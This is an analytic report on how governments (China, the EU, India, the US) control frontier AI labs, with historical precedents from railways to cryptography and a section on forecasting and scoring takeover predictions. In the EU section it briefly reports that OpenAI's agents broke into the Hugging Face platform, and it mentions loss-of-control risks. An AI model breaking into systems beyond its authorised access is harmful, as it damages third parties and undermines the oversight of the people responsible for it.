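Some labs changed their models or how they released them before the rules were final. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Besides the draft rules, the labs may also have been worried about misuse, since hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba had also kept its best model closed in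 the spring, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. But the model Moonshot weakened, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the leading open-weight model, so people who download it to avoid US government control get a model that the Chinese government may already have influenced.

### Why Beijing might not want to own a lab

The Cairo Review argues that seizing a lab would destroy the incentives that made it useful. Chinese labs depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers, contact with developers abroad and the freedom to try odd ideas. In official documents, the Chinese government promises better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes, which suggests that it knows this.

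Chinese regulators blocked the share offering of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and tightened the rules for technology companies generally. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) links this crackdown to a fall in start-ups from over 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, though the decline began before the Ant decision and a weak economy surely contributed. The crackdown also didn't prevent DeepSeek and Moonshot from appearing in 2023. The new travel rules affect incentives more directly, because they could persuade talented engineers to leave China early in their careers, before Beijing decides that they are important. Beijing imposed the rules despite this risk, so concern about incentives doesn't always stop it from tightening control.

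The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which Beijing might still consider harder measures:

- an indispensable lab resists the state's guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- war, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the country's access to compute;
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's;
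- labs move their computing to foreign clouds or offshore clusters that Beijing can't accept.

Even then, it predicts that Beijing would first try lesser steps, such as tighter licensing and restrictions on overseas access. The October draft proposes both, even though no such crisis had occurred. The fourth condition may have been partly met. In September, China's state security minister wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

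### What Brussels can demand

The European Union has no leading AI lab, but its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models there. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

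The Commission can now demand documents, test a model and order the company to fix problems. It can also require the company to withdraw the model from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission first used these powers on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Some concerned the safety and security of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

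This gives Brussels visibility and some control over permission. A lab doesn't need approval to launch a model, but the Commission can remove the model afterwards. The Commission would struggle to check many models closely, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

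Political pressure may also discourage the Commission. President Trump warned of "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Although the Commission can keep a model out of Europe, it can't make the US government let Europeans use one.

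The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit content took effect on 2 December 2026. The delays have little effect on the frontier labs' duties as model makers, which are already enforceable.

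Frightening models alone don't explain the timing of the EU's controls. The AI Act became law in August 2024, long before Mythos alarmed Washington, and the date for enforcement to begin was already set in law. Lawmakers did act partly on what they expected, as the duties on hacking and loss of control show. In Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says that "Europe anticipated this development". But the EU also postponed some of its rules in 2026, while models were becoming much more capable.

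### India's subsidies and the Sarvam stake

India influences its labs mainly by helping to pay for their computing. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government covers up to 40% of selected companies' computing costs. By August, it had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models (general models that others can adapt) and approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government has allocated 4,096 H100 chips to the best-known beneficiary, Sarvam, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023.

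In return, the government may get shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes instruments that would convert the subsidy into 1–2% of the company. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The stake was still a reported proposal in July, when Raj wrote *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. Nothing in these reports suggests that it would carry a veto or a board seat. The ByteDance holding is about the same size but came with a director, so it is much closer to control.

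The subsidy gives officials some leverage. If they withdrew the full 40%, Sarvam's bill for that computing would rise by two thirds. So far this has not stopped Sarvam from pursuing its own plans. In November it announced a service for running open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Indians argued over whether a company with public support should do that, as Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan recount in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* India also tried stronger control in March 2024, when its IT ministry told large platforms to get permission before deploying undertested models, but the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

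Some Indian critics doubt that the state should back individual companies. The entrepreneur Harish Mehta, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*, argues that a road keeps its value, whereas a model depends on continual improvement by researchers, who can leave.

India's labs are far from the frontier. By June the public programme had over 45,000 GPUs, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Even if each matched an H100, together they would provide about a fortieth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. EKA-1, a new Indian model, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The largest Chinese runs used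 about 17 times as many.

### Capability, rivalry or institutions

| | Strength of its labs | Visibility | Permission | Operational direction | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead the world | Mostly voluntary | Used case by case in mid-2026 | Attempted against Anthropic | None |
| China | Months behind | Filing and export registration | Over public chatbots; export licences proposed | Partial, through compute, state customers and guidance | Small special stakes in some companies |
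| European Union | No frontier leader | Legally enforceable | Can remove a model from its market | None | None |
| India | Far behind | Mostly what it learns as a funder | None comparable | Allocates subsidised compute | Stake of 1–2% reported |

The strength of a country's own labs is a poor guide to how much its government controls AI. China's government has more control than the US government, although China's labs are weaker, and the EU has far more legal power over AI than India, although neither has a frontier lab. The models people use in a country are also a poor guide, because Europeans and Indians use many of the same American and Chinese models, but their governments have responded to them very differently.

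Capability looks more important when one follows a single country over time, because its institutions change slowly. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing gave companies more freedom to help them catch up. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored its confidence, but the economy was weak, so Singer and Sheehan thought its next move was unusually hard to predict. The restrictions of 2026 fit this pattern. Washington also sought stronger powers after Mythos, under the same president who had scrapped Biden's reporting rule.

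Rivalry could also explain much of this. Singer and Sheehan describe a government that watches its position relative to others, which partly reflects rivalry. The travel limits and the Manus decision protect Chinese know-how from Americans but do nothing to protect the Chinese public from a dangerous model. The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code tools, however, is at least partly about misuse. Rivalry with another power also explains little of the EU's AI Act, so a government can claim real powers without being in a race.

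Each government's existing institutions best explain which tools it chose. China was vetting online content long before chatbots existed, and the EU was already using access to its market to regulate foreign technology companies. The US president fell back on old laws and informal requests. AI capability and rivalry between countries seem to better explain when governments tightened control, at least in Washington and Beijing. This supports the claim that capable models give governments a reason to use the powers they already have, which differ a great deal between countries. That is a weaker claim than saying government control is inevitable.

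Four cases can't establish even that with much confidence. The United States and China have both strong labs and an intense rivalry, while the EU and India have weaker labs and a smaller part in the race, so the effects of labs and rivalry can't be separated. A country with frontier labs and no serious rival would help separate them, but none exists.

The cases also influence one another. China's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 executive order, and its commerce ministry says it consulted international practice. If governments copy each other's rules or react to the same American model, four similar decisions may be little stronger evidence than one. The claim that control follows capability would look much weaker if an Indian lab reached the frontier and the Indian government still asked for no say over its releases.

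## How governments treated earlier strategic technologies

Older technologies provide cases of government control that AI could not have influenced. In six of the best-known American cases, the government took over railways, telephone lines and steel mills from private owners, built nuclear technology and the internet with public money, and tried to restrict cryptography as it spread without permission.

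### Taking over a working industry

Hanna estimates in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* that railways made up about a twelfth of the American economy when the country entered the First World War in April 1917. Railway executives set up a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily. Some companies wouldn't cooperate, freight piled up, and the workers were close to striking. On 28 December President Wilson gave up on the voluntary arrangement and took possession of the railways, using a power in a 1916 army spending law.

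The railway companies kept legal title to their property while officials ran the network. The government raised wages, repaired track and ordered standard designs of rolling stock. Few owners objected, because the government paid them their average operating income from three prosperous years. In 1918 Congress promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The unions wanted the state to buy the railways instead, but Congress refused, and the owners got them back on 1 March 1920.

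The case for taking the telephone and telegraph lines was much weaker. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) shows that Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted them since 1913. A bill for a permanent takeover died in committee in early 1918. That summer Burleson asked for the power again, but only for the duration of the war, as a precaution against spies and strikes. The House agreed by 222 votes to 4. Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he used it six days after signing the resolution. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified the takeover.

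The existing managers kept running the companies under government contracts. Burleson let them charge for installation, as AT&T had long wanted, and raised long-distance rates by 20%. The system still lost money, and the Treasury had to pay about $13 million. Customers resented the prices, state regulators went to court, and telephone operators who had hoped for a better employer went on strike. In June 1919 the Supreme Court sided with Burleson on prices, ruling 8–1 that Congress's war powers covered even local rates. By then he had lost most of his political support, and the companies got their lines back about a year after the takeover. Some of his policies lasted much longer. He had encouraged rival local companies to merge, which helped AT&T regain its monopoly, and the states later copied his practice of averaging prices between town and country.

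In 1952 President Truman had no authority from Congress to seize the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, though Congress had not declared war. The steelworkers were about to strike, and the companies refused the pay rise that a federal wage board had recommended unless they could also raise prices. On 8 April Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June in *Youngstown*, which would also limit a president trying to seize an AI lab today. The workers then struck for seven weeks and won roughly what the board had proposed. When the two sides settled, Truman was considering a second seizure under a different statute, which Hanna thinks would probably have given him the authority he lacked.

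In all three cases officials wanted the industry to produce more, or at least not to stop. They weren't afraid of what a train or a telephone could do. The closest parallel in AI is a lab that the military depends on and that goes bankrupt or, as Anthropic did, refuses an order. These takeovers are much weaker evidence about whether a government will stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

### Building a technology and letting go of it

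The US government paid for the atomic bomb from the start and owned the factories that made it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a peacetime monopoly. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person worked outside the government.

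By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own nuclear weapons, and American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. Congress let the companies own and run reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel until Congress passed another law in 1964, and it never relaxed its control over nuclear weapons.

The government had no such head start in cryptography outside its own agencies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. This alarmed the NSA because it threatened the agency's eavesdropping. In 1977 an NSA employee warned researchers that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then withdrew it after protests. By the early 1980s some researchers had agreed to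 show the NSA their papers before publication.

Export law still classed strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold weakened versions abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give the government a spare key to use with legal authorisation. Few people wanted to buy it on those terms, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to get round the spare key. Meanwhile, strong encryption programs spread over the internet. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the export licensing requirements.

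*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes simply that the export controls on encryption failed. They did fail to keep strong encryption from adversaries, but they also did damage. For most of the 1990s they weakened the encryption in ordinary software sold abroad, and some of that weakness remained in 2015, when researchers found many websites that still accepted the old export-grade keys.

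The internet, by contrast, moved from government to private control. The Pentagon's research agency launched its first network, ARPANET, in 1969. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation paid for a faster national network and barred most commercial traffic from it. As businesses pressed to join, Congress relaxed that restriction, and in April 1995 the foundation shut down its network and left the job to private carriers. The R Street Institute credits the internet's success to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment. That fairly describes the years after 1995 but leaves out the quarter-century of public funding before then.

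The U.S. government gave up running the internet just before it became indispensable, which is evidence against the view that control always grows with a technology's importance. But the government could still see a great deal of what passed through the network. Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale.

| Technology | Trigger | Highest level of control | Duration | What ended or loosened it |
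|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Wartime congestion and a threatened strike | Operational direction | December 1917 to March 1920 | Peace, and Congress's refusal to buy them |
| Telephone and telegraph | War, with fears of spies and strikes | Operational direction | July 1918 to July 1919 | Peace, higher prices and labour disputes |
| Nuclear technology | The wartime race for a bomb | Ownership | Broad monopoly 1946–54; weapons monopoly continues | Commercial interest in reactors |
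| Steel mills | A threatened strike during the Korean War | Operational direction | Eight weeks in 1952 | Supreme Court ruling |
| Cryptography | Academic discoveries that threatened eavesdropping | Permission, over exports | 1970s to 2000 | Spread of software, industry pressure and lawsuits |
| Internet | Military research in the Cold War | Ownership of the first network, then direction through funding | 1969 to 1995 | Commercial demand and a planned handover |

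### Whether accelerators are like uranium

People who expect or want strong state control of AI usually compare it with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI development with uranium enrichment in detail. Miners dig up uranium ore, a mill turns it into a powder called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it until it can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In AI, a factory makes accelerators and a data centre uses them to train a model. Both processes are slow, expensive and hard to hide. Strictly speaking, an accelerator is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is not used up.

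The supply of AI accelerators depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for fast memory, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This may make AI easier to control than nuclear technology. Some steps in making accelerators depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

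Frontier AI differs from the early US nuclear program in its funding. The government had paid for the nuclear program and already owned its property, so in 1946 Congress only had to decide who would manage it. Private investors own the frontier AI labs, so Washington would have to buy them.

AI also has a very large consumer market, whereas civilians had no use for plutonium in 1946. The history of nuclear technology suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because the government's monopoly began to loosen once companies saw a business in reactors. Companies already sell AI, and the government has never had a monopoly on it.

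Large data centres are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus next to a nuclear power station and argues that inspectors could monitor either one. Individual chips are much harder to detect. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, less than a hairdryer, and emits no radiation that a border guard's instruments could detect.

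The most serious problem with comparing accelerators to fissile material is that a trained model can be copied. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs fissile material to make one, but someone who copies a model's weights skips the training, and running a model takes far less compute than training one. Accelerators therefore resemble fissile material while a lab is training a model, but much less once the weights are public. They still limit how many copies someone can run, so a thief with eight accelerators could use a stolen model but couldn't offer it to millions of people.

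The nuclear precedent also doesn't support Aschenbrenner's claim that only the state could keep AI secrets from a rival. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which had military security that no AI lab can match. If a government took over a lab to stop espionage, spies might still steal the model weights.

### Whether models are like codes

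*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography instead, on the grounds that both are algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggested that governments might therefore try similar controls, and cited the attempts to regulate cryptography through export rules as a warning. The point about hardware no longer fits frontier training, which now takes a huge cluster of specialised chips, but it is still roughly right for smaller open-weight models, which run on an ordinary computer.

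Cryptography shows how little secrecy achieves when outsiders can make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a new method of encryption. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT, who were not bound by its secrecy rules, found the method independently and published it in 1977. The NSA faced the same difficulty in 2026 when it asked AI labs to pause their cryptography research, since outsiders could still make the same discoveries.

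Ideas about how to train models spread in much the same way, through papers and through researchers who change jobs. Weights are harder to reproduce, because even a graduate student who can rediscover a theorem can't recreate a trillion numbers without paying for the training run. This gives a government more time than the NSA had, though perhaps only the few months by which open-weight models trail the frontier.

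Commercial demand is at least as strong for AI as it was for encryption. Software companies in the 1990s argued that export limits were causing them to lose foreign customers to foreign rivals, and American labs can make the same argument about China's open-weight models. But the labs are less united than the software industry was. Amodei has asked for a law that could block his own company's releases, and it is hard to think of an encryption company that asked for anything similar.

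The courts also helped to loosen controls on cryptography, though less decisively than people often claim. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 three judges of a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that requiring him to get a licence violated the First Amendment. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which voided the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still have good reason to regulate what the code does.

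Under this reasoning, a paper on how to train a model would have strong protection. Weights are a harder case, because nobody wrote the numbers and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. A lab could argue that researchers do study weights, and that a model's makers express themselves through its answers. Even if a court accepted this argument, it could still allow restrictions on a model that breaks into hospital computer systems.

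Nuclear technology is the better guide to the period before a lab publishes a model's weights, when building the model still takes a building full of accelerators, and cryptography is the better guide to what happens afterward. Neither precedent makes government ownership look likely. A government that wants to act before publication, while its power is greatest, would supervise large training runs and require approval for releases, neither of which requires ownership.

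### Emergencies and what follows them

War quickly increased government control. The railways went from voluntary coordination to government operation in eight months, and the government took over the telephone system within six days of a new statute. By the last three months of the Second World War, officials were seizing about one plant a week, according to a government study that Hanna quotes. Most of these seizures settled labour disputes, and the owners usually got their plants back.

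Governments later gave up much of this control, but seldom because officials wanted to. Burleson fought to keep control of the telephones but lost, partly because Congress had tied his powers to the war and partly because the public blamed him for its telephone bills. Janson and Yoo argue that an emergency makes a measure easier to justify, but that courts may refuse to allow anything similar once the danger has passed. This is a good argument for writing an expiry date into any emergency law on AI.

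Some government controls lasted for years, and others ended without returning the business to its previous owners. The Navy took over radio in 1917 but failed to persuade Congress to make its control permanent. The Navy then refused to return the business to its previous owners because of their foreign connections, and steered it to a new American company, RCA. During the Second World War, the government took large stakes in the American subsidiaries of German and Japanese companies. It held them for a median of seven years, and kept one chemical company until 1965.

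The US government has always owned GPS. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing access drove Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems.

Controls that dealt with a shortage or a strike tended to end with the emergency. Controls that kept something dangerous or valuable away from foreigners tended to last. Cryptography was an exception, mainly because the controls on it had stopped working. Concern about AI is mostly of the second kind. A model that can break into a power grid will be just as dangerous after a crisis has passed, and that danger will have no clear end date. The quick return of the telephones is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that government control of AI would be temporary.

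### The cases people forget

These six cases are familiar largely because the government did something dramatic in them. Hanna's history is a record of nationalizations, and he says he sympathises with public ownership, so the state took control in every case he lists. Someone who picks precedents from such a list will conclude that governments always step in, because it omits the cases in which they didn't.

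Many of the missing cases are attempts that failed. President Grant and several Postmasters General supported nationalizing the telegraph, but Congress never did it in peacetime. Other cases are missing because hardly anyone tried. The American military was a crucial early customer for transistors and mainframe computers, but the companies that made them stayed private. The government still had some control over computers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Whether computers count as a case of government control therefore depends on how much control is meant.

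Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. An inventor under a secrecy order can't tell anyone about it, and a researcher who quietly agrees not to publish leaves little for historians to find. Light controls that worked are probably the most under-recorded.

The word "strategic" adds a subtler bias, because people often apply it to a technology after the government has intervened. A fair sample would start with technologies that officials called vital at the time, chosen before anyone checked what the government did next. Only such a sample could provide a base rate for AI. The famous cases can show how control begins and what tends to end it, but not how often governments take control.

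## Forecasting government control and scoring the forecasts

Forecasters make a vague claim such as "governments will take over AI" testable by turning it into a yes-or-no question, and then estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Most of their probabilities for state control of AI fall between 10% and 50%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

### Writing a question that someone can score

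A good forecasting question specifies an actor, an act, the level of control the act would give, a deadline, and the source that will decide the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) specifies nearly all of these. It asked whether the United States would impose new export controls on frontier AI development between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. The controls had to be legally enforceable and mention AI models, weights or training in their text. Controls on a single company or country didn't count, and only official documents could settle the answer. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 didn't qualify because it applied to one company, so a forecaster who predicted that exact order and answered yes could still have lost points.

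By contrast, Kalash claims that the nationalization of AI has already begun. He counts subsidies, dependence on government contracts, public wealth funds, security vetoes, equity stakes and export controls as part of it. At least one of these will always be happening somewhere, so the claim can't turn out false. It could be replaced with three questions about the United States, one for each level of control above visibility. Each would cover federal action between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 towards OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. The answers would be based on published orders, court records and company filings.

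| Level of control | Question | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Will a binding federal order keep one of these labs' general-purpose models off the US market for at least 30 days? | A delay that the lab agrees to at officials' request |
| Operational direction | Will a federal order compel one of these labs to supply a model, lift a restriction on its use, or put government work first? | A contract that the lab was free to refuse |
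| Ownership | Will the federal government hold more than half the votes in one of these labs or its parent company? | Warrants, non-voting shares or a minority stake |

The wording settles hard cases in advance. Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 18 days in June, so a repeat of that order would not last long enough to count. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 would not count either, because no order compelled it. Someone who thinks governments really control labs through quiet requests would need a separate question about requests.

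Secret control is harder to score. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a play-money betting question, resolves to "no" if the facts are still unclear 30 days after the deadline. This rule is convenient, but it counts secret control as no control. If the NSA has been slowing unreleased models, as VandeHei reported, a question like this would miss it.

### Base rates

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. With only a few cases, the raw share can be far too high or low. Two out of two, for example, would give 100%. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. If the event happened in *k* of *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is therefore (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula follows from assuming that every possible rate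 was equally likely before any cases were seen.

The six famous American cases (railways, telephones, nuclear technology, steel mills, cryptography and the internet) can support almost any answer, depending on what one counts.

| Cases | Event | How often | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six | Permission or a higher level of control | 6 of 6 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| The six | Operational direction or ownership | 5 of 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
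| The six, plus transistors and mainframe computers | Operational direction or ownership | 5 of 8 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| The six | Ownership, including technologies the government paid for from the start | 2 of 6 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| The six | Government takes ownership from private owners | 0 of 6 | 1/8 = 0.13 |

Adding two technologies that stayed under private control to the sample lowers one estimate from 0.75 to 0.60, and a fair sample would probably include many more of them.

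Anderson-Samways and Delaney gathered a larger sample for a 2025 forecasting workshop, which they describe in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They sorted 35 American innovations into five reference classes and counted how often a government-led project had built the technology and acquired the result. The share was 23% for past AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% for megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes. A model that weighted them equally gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

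These shares depend on which moment in a technology's history is counted. The aeroplane was private in the Wright brothers' day but state-directed by the time of the Second World War bomber factories. The shares also describe who built a technology, whereas most people worried about AI want to know whether the state will take over what companies have already built.

American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that the Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies. These stakes may be a more current reference class, but the formula can't be applied to them. Nobody has counted the companies in which officials considered a stake and decided against it, so *n* is unknown.

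A forecast with a deadline also needs a rate per year. The federal government has not taken over a frontier lab in any year from 2023 to 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance of a takeover in 2027. Applying the rule year by year gives a 3/8 chance, or about 38%, of at least one takeover by the end of 2029. Starting the count in 2016, the year after OpenAI's founding, lowers that estimate to 3/15, or 20%.

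### Conditioning on capability

People who expect state control usually think it depends on how capable AI becomes, so it helps to forecast the capability separately. The workshop set the threshold at an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test whether a system meets this threshold by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams produced them.

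Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of reaching this milestone by some date is 0.6. Suppose also that the chance of government control is 0.5 if AI reaches the milestone and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then

P(control) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The workshop's eleven participants also arrived at 34%, but they had to assume that someone in the United States would reach the milestone by the end of 2035. Their 0.34 therefore corresponds to the 0.5 in the example, and replacing 0.5 with 0.34 lowers the total to about 0.24.

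The milestone's probability is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters misjudged Cybench, a test of hacking ability, partly because they did not extrapolate its existing trend. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, where their median forecast was 88% and the actual result was 81%. In the example above, every 0.1 added to the milestone's probability adds 0.04 to the probability of control.

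The argument for state control has five premises. If each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Someone who finds every premise convincing should therefore still expect at least one to be false. But governments could take control for another reason, such as public anger over lost jobs. If there is a 0.2 chance of control even when at least one premise is false, the total probability of state control rises to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46.

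Multiplying probabilities also misleads people who judge each premise in isolation. Officials who believe that AI threatens the state's survival are more likely to want to make decisions about it, so the later premise should get a higher probability if the earlier one is accepted. People can also make an argument look weak, without new evidence against its conclusion, by splitting it into more steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each give a probability of about 0.11.

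### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. If government control doesn't come by the deadline, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a forecast of 0.34 scores about 0.12. If it does come, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.01 and the 0.34 forecast scores about 0.44.

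One result can't settle which forecaster had the better judgement. If the true chance of control was 0.9, control would still fail to arrive one time in ten, and the better forecaster would then get the worse score. The result is still evidence for the cautious forecaster, who gave "no control" a probability of 0.66, while the confident one gave it 0.1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the cautious one by 6.6 to 1, but the next question could easily reverse that. A fair comparison needs many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same election or crisis.

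### Forecasts still open

Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, depicts the US government in a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027, with control over key training and deployment decisions. Neither forecast includes a probability that could be scored. If Aschenbrenner's confidence amounted to a probability of 0.9, his Brier score at the end of 2028 will be 0.01 if such a project has existed and 0.81 if it hasn't. Deciding what counts as a government project is a larger difficulty. His supporters could argue that the NSA's testing of unreleased models already qualifies. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's stricter definition, the government must decide when training starts and stops and must also acquire the finished model. No publicly known American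 project met that definition in early December 2026.

Participants disagreed a good deal about how likely government control was. The policy experts averaged 40% and the professional forecasters 28%, and the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The overall forecast was 34%, of which 14 percentage points went to a government-led consortium of labs, 9 to a single contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to nationalizing a company partway through the work, and 3 to legally compelling one. Discussion barely changed anyone's mind, so sharing arguments probably won't be enough to resolve the disagreement.

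Public forecasts of a takeover vary just as much. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in late 2025, with 82 forecasters and a deadline at the end of 2028. On Kalshi, where people bet real money, PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a 37% chance on 18 March 2026 that the government would take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI (2026) later recorded 40%. Kalshi's question allows an extra year, and the March price came just after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

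Forecasts of nationalization are even further apart. In early 2025, Manifold gave a 42% chance that a top American lab would be nationalized by 2030. In Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 69 forecasters gave only a 12% chance that the group would be part of a nationalized organisation. A government could nationalize a lab that never builds AGI, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) showed 75% for "soft" and 40% for "hard" nationalization of any frontier lab, but only two people had answered.

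Some of these prices respond strongly to talk. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays. In June 2026, the implied chance that the government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 went from 18% to 64% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026). There was still no deal by about the start of October. If the year ends without one, the 18% forecast will score 0.03 and the 64% forecast 0.41, where lower is better.

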